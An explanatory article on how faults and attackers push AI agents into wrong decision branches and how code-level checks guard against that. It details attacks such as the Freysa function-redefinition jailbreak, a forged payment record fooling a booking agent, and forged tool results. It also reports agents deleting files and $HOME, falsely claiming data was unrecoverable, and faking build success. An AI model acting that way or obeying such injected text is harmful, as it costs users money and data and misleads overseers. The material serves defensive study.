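# How faults and attackers push AI agents into the wrong decision branch, and how branches are tested

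## How AI agents evaluate conditions and take branches

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The agent cannot know in advance what a tool will return, so much of its work is choosing what to do based on the result. For example, it might publish a release if the tests pass, or ask for another card if the bank declines the first. Programmers call the check that decides such a choice a condition, and each course of action it can lead to a branch.

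An agent that handles refund claims for a shop might choose between two branches. If the goods arrived damaged and cost under $100, the agent pays the refund. Otherwise, it passes the case to a member of staff.

A condition misfire occurs when an agent judges a false condition true or a true condition false. The agent then takes a false branch, one that the facts do not warrant. The error is hard to spot from the action alone because the agent may otherwise follow its instructions and call a permitted tool with well-formed arguments.

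### The loop and the code around it

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps. The model receives one prompt from the developer and one from the user. It may then fetch background documents and reason in writing about what to do. Next it produces a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call. The result, called an observation, is added to the model's context (the running text from which the model produces its next output), and the loop starts again. In the refund case, one pass retrieves the order record, another retrieves a description of the customer's photograph, and a third ends in a payment or a handover.

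The model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model, parses that text, runs tools and keeps state. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. The paper singles out the part of a harness whose behaviour depends, directly or through intermediate values, on the model's output. In its example, the model's response determines which branch the code takes. For each tool call in the response, the code looks up the tool's name in a table, parses the arguments and runs the function. If the response contains no tool calls, no function runs. If the name is missing from the table, the lookup fails.

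### Four places where a condition can live

The most familiar place to evaluate a branch condition is in program code. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 conditions that depend on model output, from ten agents, and sorted them by what they test. About 47% check only whether a value is present or has the right shape, 33% compare it with a given value or pattern, 15% check a size or threshold, and 4% apply a policy. The refund harness might check that the model's output has a field called "decision" and that the field contains "pay". Such a test runs exactly as the programmer wrote it, but it checks the model's output and not the lamp, so it can come out true even when the lamp has no scratch.

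The shop can also write its refund rule into the prompt in plain English and leave the judgement to the model. Users do the same when they give an agent an if-else instruction that depends on something it will look up later. No code then tests the condition, so the model has to decide what counts as damage and whether the cost includes shipping.

A third place for a branch is a plan that the model writes before it reads any outside data. The plan might have these steps: look up the order, examine the photograph, pay if both tests pass, and otherwise hand over. Several defences in the review by Wang and colleagues rely on planning first, because a planner that sees only the trusted request cannot pick up extra steps from a web page. The plan fixes which branches exist, but the choice between them still depends on data the agent reads later. Branch steering exploits this by feeding the agent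 false data so that it takes a branch its plan already permits.

Finally, a condition can decide whether the agent runs at all. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Microsoft AI Red Team white paper, April 2025), Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe event-driven agents, which monitor events and act on them independently of the user. For example, a refund agent might start whenever an email arrives with "damaged" in its subject line. If that condition misses a genuine claim, the agent doesn't run, so its own log contains nothing to investigate.

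One refund can involve all four. The email starts the agent, a tool describes the photograph, the model judges the damage and the price, the plan selects the payment step, and the harness finds "pay" in the output and calls the bank. This chain of events and data, which leads the agent to judge a condition true, is called a trigger path. Each stage relies on the previous stage's result without checking it, so an error near the start can affect the payment.

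### How a condition misfires

Let x be the state of the world when the agent acts, and let c(x) be the correct verdict on the condition, 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The agent has no direct access to x, so it computes its own verdict, ĉ(o), from an observation o. A misfire occurs when ĉ(o) ≠ c(x). *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model for agents that operate databases and servers. The agent sees an observation but not the true state, and a test on the true state determines whether the proposed action is safe.

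If two states of the world produce the same observation but the condition holds in only one of them, any verdict the agent gives on that observation will be wrong in one of the two states. Fixing this requires a better observation, not a more capable model. The agent's confidence has the same limit because it also depends on the observation. When Zheng and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their proposed actions, the answers barely separated safe actions from unsafe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the two largest models scored 0.49 and 0.53.

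To find the ways a misfire can happen, split the distance between ĉ(o) and c(x) into steps. Let x₀ be the world at the moment of reading, which may differ from x, the world at the moment of acting. Let c(o) be the verdict that the intended rule gives on the facts in the observation, and c′(o) the verdict of the rule as the agent has come to interpret it. The agent is right whenever

ĉ(o) = c′(o) = c(o) = c(x₀) = c(x).

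If the two ends differ, at least one equality in the middle has failed, and each failure has its own cause.

| Equality that fails | Cause | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ĉ(o) = c′(o) | The model reasons badly from sound inputs | The order lists three lamps at $38 each and the model adds them up to $96 |
| c′(o) = c(o) | Someone has reinterpreted the rule | A customer persuades the agent that "damaged" covers a colour he dislikes |
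| c(o) = c(x₀) | The observation is false, or omits a fact that matters | The order record prices a $240 lamp at $24 |
| c(x₀) = c(x) | The observation has gone stale | The agent reads a cost of $95, and then a customs charge raises it to $112 |

Every verdict is either 0 or 1, so each failed equality flips the value, and the agent takes the wrong branch exactly when an odd number of equalities fail. Two faults can cancel out: an agent that reads a false price and then adds incorrectly may still hand over the right case. A correct outcome is therefore weak evidence that the agent judged the condition correctly.

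Staleness has a longer history than the other causes. Security engineers call it the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the definition to agents: the agent reads or validates a state in one step and acts on it in the next, but the state changes in between. Language models lengthen the gap because they take time to produce an answer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the weakness of browser agents to this delay. The page's scripts and timers keep running while the model chooses its next click, and the agent cannot combine the check and the click into one indivisible step.

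A stale observation causes a misfire only when c(x₀) differs from c(x), and many changes in the world leave the condition's value the same. Zheng and colleagues tested this on sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation, such as promoting a data snapshot to live use, by altering a record between the reading and the write. Some alterations made the action unsafe (the snapshot failed its validation), while others were harmless (an audit counter went up). In 1,600 scripted trials with harmless alterations, a guard that blocked whenever the record's version number had changed stopped 80% of the actions. A guard that re-evaluated the condition at the moment of writing stopped none. Neither let through an unsafe write in the hazards that the guards were designed to cover, but the second guard missed all five further hazards that its written condition did not include. Similarly, the refund agent should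 hold up a payment for a customs charge but not for a clerk's note on the order, and re-evaluating the condition will catch the charge only if the rule includes the full cost.

In the same experiments, some models made errors even when their inputs were correct. Each model had to copy the record's version number into its proposal. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had just read in 43.7% of proposals, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 36.5%, while the Qwen and Gemma models copied faithfully. When a guard relied on the model's copy and the record happened to advance to the number the model had written, the check passed and an unsafe action went through. These are small models, and the rates should not carry over to frontier systems. Still, copying a number is about the easiest thing an agent has to do with an observation. The remedy was to have the harness store the number instead.

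### What the two errors cost

In a false positive, the agent pays when it should not. For example, a customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp and the agent transfers $90. The money is hard to recover, and a customer who has learned what works can do it again with another order. In a false negative, an honest customer's lamp arrives in pieces, but the photograph is dark and the agent judges the lamp intact. A staff member reviews the case the next day and pays, so the shop loses a few minutes of work and some goodwill.

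In an example with invented but plausible figures, a wrongful payment costs $90 and a needless handover costs $6. If p is the probability that the condition holds given the observation, paying has an expected cost of 90(1 − p) and handing over has an expected cost of 6p. Paying is cheaper only when p exceeds 90/96, or about 94%, so this shop should want an agent that hands over doubtful cases. The asymmetry depends on what the branches do, and it reverses for a condition such as "freeze the account if the login looks stolen", where a false negative lets the thief carry on.

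Cautious guards can also prevent an agent from completing a task safely. Across all the scripted trials by Zheng and colleagues, the guard that re-evaluated the condition allowed safe completion in 74.4% of cases, compared with 38.1% for the version-number guard. Both guards performed equally well on the hazards they were built for.

### False instructions and false facts

An agent can take the wrong branch by accident or because someone attacks it. The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) defines it similarly. A conventional program receives different kinds of input through separate channels, but a language model receives the developer's prompt, the user's request and every observation as one sequence of text. Wang and colleagues point out that the markers between these parts do not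 isolate them from one another. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes the order of authority that agents are supposed to respect, which is developer, operator, user and then environment. Chu calls the failure of this ranking "principal trust inversion", in which the agent treats the lowest-ranking source as an authority. This happens, for example, when an agent obeys an order to approve a refund that is written in the refund claim itself.

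An attacker can mislead an agent with a false fact instead of a command. The claim states that the courier has confirmed the damage, and the agent applies the shop's own rule to that statement and pays. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) compares the two kinds of attack. A user asks an agent to order rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9 and an honest competitor is rated 4.5, and the attacker controls only the descriptive tags on his own listing. When the tags contain a command to order from him, a guardrail on the agent's actions detects the attempted takeover and blocks the order. When the tags instead claim a platform rating of 4.9, the agent chooses his restaurant and the guardrail allows the order, because the user wanted to order from the top-rated restaurant.

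In the notation above, the false rating corrupts o but leaves the rule c unchanged. A filter that searches for commands finds none, and the action passes a check on whether it suits the request. The agent also can't simply ignore what others have written. *AgentDrift* (2026) describes the observation channel as content that the agent did not write and on which its next action depends. A refund agent that ignored such content could never establish that anything was broken. Kariyappa and colleagues propose asking what each source has the authority to establish. For example, a merchant's tags may describe its food but may not set a platform rating, even a correct one.

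Facts and instructions can be hard to tell apart. "The refund limit is now $500" is worded as a fact, but an agent that accepts it has changed its rule.

An outsider can also add a condition that the owner never wrote. Bryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants an entry in an email assistant's long-term memory, after which the assistant sends the attacker a copy whenever the user asks it to email something. The agent correctly judges each time that the user has asked for an email, so the condition doesn't misfire in the sense defined above. The fault is the presence of the condition itself. Because the owner never wrote such a rule, there is no c(x) to compare the agent's verdict with.

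### A problem without a common name

The literature has no single name for these failures. The 2025 white paper by Bryan and colleagues has an entry called "agent flow manipulation", in which an attacker compromises part of a system to end, redirect or otherwise alter its flow. In their scenario, a crafted prompt causes one agent to finish its output with the word STOP, which the framework treats as the signal to finish. The output meets the harness's condition, so the process ends before the work is done. The entry covers failures that are caused by an attacker and expected in multi-agent systems, so it does not fit a lone refund agent that adds up three prices wrongly. The nearest heading for that error is "incorrect decision-making", which the white paper lists among the effects of failures.

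Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added "session context contamination", where an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases later reasoning without any single step setting off an alarm. This term comes closer to describing the false fact, but it too covers only attacks. Academic papers name related problems. Wang and colleagues use "branch divergence" when fabricated facts send an if-else rule the wrong way, Kariyappa and colleagues use "state corruption", and *Conartist* (2026) uses "deceptive premises" for plausible statements that an attacker leaves in files and web pages the agent is likely to read. These terms also cover only attacks, so they exclude an accidental arithmetic error, even though the payment service receives the same call either way.

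## The Gemini CLI file loss and other misfires without an attacker

An agent can take the wrong branch even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The best-known case, from July 2025, involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to most published accounts, the agent misjudged whether a command had worked and then destroyed a user's files. However, the user appears to have found the files later. If so, the agent's mistake was different from the one those accounts describe.

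### Anuraag Gupta's missing files

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware who says he is not a developer, was trying out coding agents. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* traces the trouble to a simple request to move some files. Gupta asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project", according to commenters who quote the request in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage.

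Gemini correctly found that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so as a workaround it tried to make a new folder beside the current one and move everything there. It ran `mkdir` with the path `..\anuraag_xyz project`, where the two dots mean one level up from the current folder. It then ran `move` with the same path as the destination and an asterisk, which here matches every file in the current folder but no subfolders. The files left the folder, and Gemini went on to move the subfolders separately. Gupta could not find the new folder. He asked Gemini to undo the moves, but the attempt failed.

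Gupta blamed a failed `mkdir` command, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). In his account, the command created no folder, but Gemini carried on as if it had. Moving the files then destroyed them because of the way Windows handles a missing destination.

If the destination of a Windows `move` command is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the command renames the file, using the last part of the path as the new name. Suppose an agent moves notes.txt, plan.txt and code.py, with one command each, to a folder called "project" that does not exist. The first command renames notes.txt to "project". The second gives plan.txt the same name and, if there is no confirmation prompt, overwrites the first file. The third overwrites that file in the same way, leaving only the contents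 of code.py. Ending the path with a backslash prevents this, because Windows then requires the destination to be a folder. When one commenter on frontpage tried it, Windows reported that it could not find the path and moved nothing.

Gupta wrote his analysis with the help of AI and said that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows commands work. Other commenters disputed it. Two of them pointed out that a single `move` with an asterisk does not overwrite one file after another, because Windows can't move multiple files to a single file when several files match and the destination does not exist. (A third claimed that Windows creates the missing folder.) One of the two also noted that `move` normally asks before it overwrites anything, except when a batch file runs it. If the files had overwritten one another, the last one should still have been beside the original folder under the new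 name, but nobody had seen it there.

The final comment in the thread quotes a later GitHub message in which Gupta said he had found the files in the root of the C: drive "upon a deeper search" and apologised for the alarm. He still thought the bug was valid, though "not nearly as severe". This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the commenters' technical objections better than the overwriting story. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records the original version, in which the moves overwrote all but one file.

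### Which condition misfired

Gemini's plan contained an unwritten condition, "if the folder now exists, move the files into it". If `mkdir` did fail, the agent judged that condition true when it was false. Gupta proposed a read-after-write check, in which the agent looks at the disk after a command that is supposed to change it. With the folder missing, listing it would have returned an error, and the agent would have taken the other branch and stopped before moving anything.

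An easier check is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. Gemini CLI's documentation page *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* lists an exit code among the values that the tool returns to the model, along with the command's output and error messages. But an exit code reflects only the program's or the harness's own record of what happened, which can be wrong. In *Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, a bug report about the coding editor Cursor, a user describes commands that all returned 0 and did nothing whenever the folder's path contained a "#" character, so an agent that relied on the exit code would have taken the success branch every time.

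The files' reappearance in the root of the drive suggests another error. One commenter on frontpage had guessed that `mkdir` succeeded but that the two dots in the path led somewhere unexpected, because the tool was running from a different folder than Gemini assumed. If so, Gemini may have been right that the folder existed but wrong about its location. Listing `..\anuraag_xyz project` would not have caught the mistake, because the listing would have started from the same wrong place and found the folder. The agent would have needed to check the full path, starting with the drive letter. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it shows why a verification step must not rely on the assumption it is meant to verify.

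In its last judgement, Gemini told Gupta, "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data." It could not find the files, but its claim to have lost the data was false if Gupta's later message is accurate. Gemini also had no good grounds for the claim at the time. It wrote in the same message that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and that folder would look empty whether the files had been destroyed or were elsewhere on the disk. The warranted branch was to say that the location was unknown and suggest searching the whole drive. Gupta wrote that Gemini's responses, and a later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole".

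### What the confession is worth

Much of the press coverage quoted Gemini's apology, which described its actions as gross incompetence and explained that `mkdir` had probably failed silently. The model wrote this explanation from the record of commands and outputs it already had, without any new observation of the rest of the disk, so the explanation shouldn't be treated as especially authoritative.

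| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The files left the original folder | Gupta and the session record |
| Subfolders remained after the first move | The session record, as a commenter describes it |
| `mkdir` failed silently | Gemini's explanation afterwards |
| Each file overwrote the one before | Gupta's AI-assisted analysis |
| The data was lost | Gemini's explanation afterwards |
| The files were in the root of C: | Gupta's later message, quoted by a commenter |

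Commenters on frontpage argued about whether it is ever useful to ask a model why it did something. One said the model can only role-play how a human might answer. Another replied that the model can at least read its context, which some interfaces hide from the user, and so may detect that a command's output was cut short. A third suggested giving the model an invented record of actions it never took and asking why it took them, predicting that it would supply reasons. The second commenter's point is fair, but it makes the model's explanation only a lead to check against the log.

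In the same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that the coding agent Replit had deleted his company's production database. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants*, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin found that the rollback worked. Both agents told their users that the data was beyond recovery, and a user who believes that may stop looking for it or, worse, overwrite what is left.

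### Smaller accidents

Users of other coding agents also posted reports in the discussion on frontpage. These are anecdotes from mid-2025, without logs, but several describe a condition going wrong in a recognisable way.

One user gave Claude a to-do list with some items already ticked and a rule to work through the rest. Claude picked a ticked item, "write database queries", deleted the existing files in that directory and started writing them again. When the user asked why, Claude answered that it had seen files there and removed them. It treated the files as an obstacle, although they were evidence that the task was done.

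Another user described the opposite error. Claude ran its own tests, couldn't read the terminal output and assumed the tests had failed when they had passed. It then tried several simpler versions of the code until one run happened to produce output it could read. This false negative wasted only time and tokens, which is probably why such cases attract less attention.

In a third report, an agent could not run a program because the machine had no display. It declared the build successful anyway and, as a test, ran a command that printed "Built successfully". The agent had written its own observation, so the condition "the output reports success" was true whether or not the program worked. A harness that searched the output for that phrase would also have accepted it.

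### The Codex deletions

A year later, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. On 16 July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the company had investigated a handful of reports. Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly occurred when users gave Codex full access to the machine, with no sandbox (an environment that limits which files a program can touch) and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` to set up a temporary directory, and mistakenly deleted `$HOME` itself.

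`$HOME` is a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, which contains their documents, settings and keys. Programs often write files there, so pointing the variable at a temporary folder is a sensible way to keep a test from cluttering the real one. But if the variable has gone back to its normal value by the time the agent cleans up, a command to delete `$HOME` deletes the real folder. This can happen when a harness starts a new shell for each command, because a change made to a variable in one shell is lost when that shell closes. Sottiaux did not say in the statement whether this was the cause.

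On this account, the Codex fault was a wrong value, the argument of the delete command, rather than a wrong condition. The decision to remove a temporary folder was reasonable, and a human developer would have taken the same branch. The relative path in the Gemini case may have failed in a similar way, since the locations that `..` and `$HOME` refer to depend on where and when a command runs.

The distinction affects which repair would work. A test just before the deletion, such as "continue only if this path lies inside the temporary directory", would have added the missing branch and could have saved users' files, whereas better judgement about when to clean up would not have. The sandbox and the automatic review that Sottiaux mentions offer similar protection from outside the model, but the users in the most common cases had switched both off.

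### Agents that never ask whether to proceed

In these incidents, the agent continued when stopping would have been better. One commenter on frontpage wrote that Gemini's phrase "Let's try a different approach" also makes him nervous when Claude uses it, because it tends to appear when the task has become impossible and the agent should tell the user.

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) call this tendency blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The tasks run in OSWorld, an existing test environment with real applications, and cover three patterns.

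- In tasks that test contextual reasoning, the request looks harmless until the agent takes account of what is in the files or on the screen.
- Ambiguous tasks leave out something the agent needs to know, and it has to choose between asking and guessing.
- The remaining tasks set contradictory or infeasible goals, so no sequence of actions can satisfy the request.

In each pattern, the user leaves a condition unstated, and the agent has to identify it before judging whether it holds. The condition may be that the action is still appropriate, that the agent knows enough, or that the task can be done at all. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the average rate of blind goal-directedness was 80.8%. Language models did the grading and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. Prompts that told the agents to take more care reduced the rate, but a substantial risk remained.

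The study also describes agents that focused on how to carry out an action without considering whether they should. Others justified an action on the grounds that the user had asked for it. Some reasoned correctly but then took a branch that contradicted their reasoning, an error that a safeguard could miss if it only reads the model's reasoning.

The 80.8% is roughly a miss rate, meaning how often the agent goes ahead when it should not. It isn't the chance that an agent will misbehave on an ordinary request, because the researchers wrote every task to contain a reason for hesitation, and most requests to move a file contain none. The tests also predate the current generation of models.

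### Conditions that expire before the agent acts

The time-of-check to time-of-use problem can also occur without an attacker. An agent's observation becomes outdated before the agent acts on it, for example because a colleague edits a file the agent has just read or another customer buys the last seat on a flight.

A simple model shows how the risk depends on the delay. Suppose that changes which would reverse the condition arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and that t seconds pass between the check and the action. The probability of at least one such change is

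1 − e^(−λt).

If the seat sells on average ten minutes after the agent looks, a 40-second delay gives a risk of about 6.4%, and a 2-second delay gives 0.33%. When the delay is short, the risk is nearly proportional to its length, so acting quickly after the check removes most of the risk, but a small amount remains however quick the agent is.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong measured the problem on 66 realistic user tasks and tried three countermeasures from systems security. Prompt rewriting, which rephrases the request so that the agent is less likely to plan a check far from the action that depends on it, reduced the number of vulnerable plans by only 3%. State monitoring looks for risky sequences of tool calls, and automated detection reached at most 25% accuracy. Tool fusing combines the check and the action into one tool, which shortened the window between them by 95%. With all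 three in place, the share of executed runs containing such a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

These percentages count openings in which a change could cause a misfire. Accidental misfires will be rarer, because something relevant has to change during the window. Still, the 95% contrasts sharply with the fall from 12% to 8%. Fusing makes a particular gap very short, but someone has to anticipate which check belongs with which action and build the combined tool. An agent that chooses its own steps will keep producing pairs of checks and actions that nobody anticipated.

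### How often agents misapply rules unprovoked

Incident reports can't give a base rate, because people don't report the times an agent correctly declines to delete something. Sottiaux's "handful of reports" therefore has no total to compare it with. Benchmarks of customer-service agents come closer to measuring a base rate, because they track how often an agent completes a job correctly under a written policy with many conditions.

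*τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent must follow rules on matters such as returns and cancellations, and the test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half the tasks. The benchmark also repeats each task and measures how often an agent succeeds every time. For eight attempts at the same shop task, that rate was below 25%. This standard is strict, since an agent with an independent 90% chance on each attempt would succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time. But a shop that handles the same kind of refund all day needs that consistency.

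*SOPBench* (Li and colleagues, 2025) tests conditional rules more directly, by checking whether agents follow standard operating procedures such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account. It has more than 900 cases in seven service domains, and several otherwise strong models passed between 30% and 50% of them.

An agent can fail a task because a condition misfires, but also because it calls a tool wrongly, misunderstands the customer or stops early. Even if every failure were a misfire, the error rate for a single decision would be much lower than the failure rate for the task. If a task contains n conditions and the agent judges each correctly with independent probability q, it gets them all right with probability qⁿ. An agent that passes half of its tasks, with ten conditions in each, would have q = 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, and so misjudge roughly one condition in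 fifteen. If some of the failures had other causes, the misfire rate would be lower still.

Both benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced, so their results describe how agents performed in 2024 and 2025 and should not be treated as current rates. Even a better model that misjudged only 1% of conditions would get at least one wrong in almost 10% of tasks with ten conditions, without any attacker.

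## Freysa and a booking agent, where users changed or faked the condition

Users can also cause misfires on purpose. In a public game in 2024, a player changed the meaning of an agent's rule and took its money. In a demonstration published in 2026, a security researcher faked the payment that another agent's rule required, without changing the rule.

### The Freysa game

Freysa was an agent that held a cryptocurrency prize, and its developers challenged the public to talk it into paying out. According to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*, they released the game on 22 November 2024, and a player won it within a week. The agent could call approveTransfer, which sent the prize to the player, or rejectTransfer, which refused the request. The developers instructed it in its prompt never to send the money, whatever anyone said, and added that this rule "cannot change under any circumstances". Anyone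 could read the prompt and the source code.

The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports 195 players, 482 attempts and a final prize of $47,316.05. The last message cost about $445, so by then a message was worth its price to anyone who thought it had a 1% chance of success. Some players posed as security auditors, and one argued that paying out would build trust between humans and machines, but none of these attempts worked.

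The winner, known as p0pular.eth, got Freysa to pay out without asking it to break its rule. Willison found what he thinks is the winning conversation in the site's source code. In it, the player claimed to open a new session with administrator access and demanded a tool call with no explanation. The player repeated that Freysa must protect the treasury, but redefined its two functions so that approving was for money coming in and rejecting was for money going out. The player then announced a $100 contribution. Freysa called approveTransfer, and the function's code, which the message could not alter, sent the player the whole prize.

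Even when a rule says "never", the agent has to decide whether a particular call counts as sending money, and the message changed that decision. Under the new definitions, a contribution helps the treasury and approving is how the agent accepts one. Freysa could therefore follow its rule as it now understood it and still take the only branch the rule forbade.

The message also announced a $100 deposit, which The Decoder describes as fake. The fake deposit mattered less than the redefinition. The call would have released the prize even if the player had really sent $100, but Freysa would have had no reason to call approveTransfer if he had announced a contribution without redefining anything.

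PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* quotes a marketing executive at the security firm Huntress, who said the winning strategy was to ask the system to ignore all previous instructions. That fits the part of the message that pretended to start a new session, but it omits that the message kept the most important instruction and used it. He also said that production systems in finance and healthcare would have blocked such an attempt, but offered no test results.

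The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the case as a realised incident with harm to property, in *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024). "Harm" is a strong word for the loss of a prize that the organisers had invited people to win. One success in 482 attempts isn't a usable failure rate, because the players tried different messages and learned as they went. The success wasn't a fluke, though, since a second round with a lower cap on fees ended in a similar way, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

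### The free flight

Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that books flights. Amit works for Akamai, a security vendor that sells a firewall for AI applications, and his post of 17 July 2026 recommends that product. He calls Varda representative of real systems but does not name the model behind it or give a success rate. The post therefore shows how such an attack could work, but it is not evidence that any airline has lost a ticket this way.

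Varda normally searches for flights, takes payment and then issues the ticket. Its prompt forbids it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. Amit worked out this rule by asking the agent about its procedures and studying the wording of its refusals. He then made an ordinary test booking and asked to see what the payment tool had returned, which showed him the format of a genuine payment record.

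For the attack, he looked up a flight costing $602.24 and typed a made-up payment record for that amount into the chat, followed by a made-up reply in which Varda appeared to accept the payment. When he asked for the ticket, the agent found the payment record in its conversation history and called the booking tool. The booking server required a transaction number but could not check that it belonged to a real payment, so it confirmed the flight.

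Real assistants disclose some of what such an attacker needs. In an earlier study, Akamai asked chatbots on more than 170 websites simple questions, without any tricks, and got informative answers to 40% of its questions about what the chatbots were not allowed to do. Many of those answers named broad categories, such as legal advice or confidential data. An attacker would have to probe further to learn the exact precondition for a refund or a ticket, which Akamai did not try to do.

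### A changed rule and a faked fact

Freysa's player got the agent to apply a different rule from the one its developers intended, so c′(o) differed from c(o) in the notation used earlier. Amit left the rule intact but corrupted the observation o. Varda's verdict was correct for the record it had, but c(o) no longer matched c(x₀).

An auditor would find the two faults in different ways. Suppose the auditor stops each agent just before it acts and asks it to state its rule. Varda would state the right rule, and the auditor would find the fault only by comparing the payment record with the payments database. In Freysa's case there was no record to compare, but the agent's account of what approveTransfer does would not have matched the code.

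### How often forged records work

A larger experiment supplies the success rates that Amit's post lacks. Between March and August 2026, APort Technologies ran a public contest in which people tried to make a banking agent pay recipients outside its policy. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, with and without a check in code that compared each transfer with the policy before the transfer ran. Uchibeke founded APort, which develops the check, so he has an interest in the result. But he has released the data and scoring code, and the score depends only on which transfers the agent executed.

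In 103 of the attacks, the user's message contained a forged tool result made to look as though the agent had already verified the recipient. When these attacks were replayed in full without the check, they produced 111 forbidden transfers in 1,441 tests, or 7.7%. Seven models made such transfers, and the other seven, including GPT-6 Astra and all the Claude and Gemini models, made none. When the models saw only the attacker's final message, one test in 532 led to a forbidden transfer, so the earlier conversation seems to have mattered a great deal. All 103 attacks came from only eight sessions, and better forgeries might have fooled more models.

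With the check in place, the same forgeries produced no forbidden transfers in 1,234 tests. The check ignores the conversation and looks up the recipient on the list of permitted ones, which a forged receipt doesn't alter. Across all the policy levels that allowed payments only to listed recipients, forbidden transfers occurred in 140 of 76,842 tests without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. The agents also made permitted payments in 25,370 of the tests with the check, so it did not block every payment.

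### Moving the condition into code

Amit's remedy for Varda is similar. The booking server should look up the transaction number in the payments database before it issues a ticket. The condition then depends on whether somebody paid, so a made-up record in the chat has no effect.

Amit's test booking had given him a genuine transaction number, though, and a server that only looked up whether the number existed would accept it again. The server also needs to check that the payment came from this customer, covers this fare and hasn't already been used for another ticket.

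For Freysa, the developers could have removed the transfer function or had the code refuse every outgoing payment. Either would have enforced the rule whatever the agent believed the function meant, but nobody could have won the game. Uchibeke's contest included a level like this, where the policy granted no permission to pay. The prompt at that level told the model to call the transfer tool anyway, and the check denied all 9,385 calls. He acknowledges that no payments went through because the level was designed that way, and that the result doesn't show how hard the attacks were to resist.

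*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three strengths of constraint. A program can ask the model to respect a constraint, test the result in code, or withhold the capability so that a violation is impossible. The researchers examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model, and found that 67% of the constraints applied in the prompt were only requests. Freysa's rule and Varda's were also only requests.

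A test in code may check only the model's opinion, as the refund harness does when it looks for the word "pay". Weng and colleagues give the example of STORM, a research agent that asks a model for a yes or no on whether a user's topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Even a stricter comparison would not have protected Freysa if the code had only asked the model whether the transfer was incoming.

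A company policy may contain dozens of conditions, and writing a check for each by hand is slow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies before each tool call. The facts for these rules come from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. This would expose Varda's fake payment, because the harness runs the tools and can record that no payment call took place.

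On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench tests of customer-service agents, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's data-changing calls broke the policy, compared with 2.6% when the rules were enforced. The agent also completed more tasks consistently with the rules in force. Under a more lenient reading of when the customer has to confirm, the unguarded rate drops to 36.8%, but the improvement is still large. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which expresses the policy in the formal proof language Lean, had a comparable result on the same benchmark, where unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none, with no significant change in task success.

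Automatic translation of instructions into rules introduces its own faults. The model used by Yu and colleagues translated an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the authentication tools, so no conversation could have got past the rule. Their system tests rules for such defects before they go live, and only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline passed.

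### Decisions that code cannot settle

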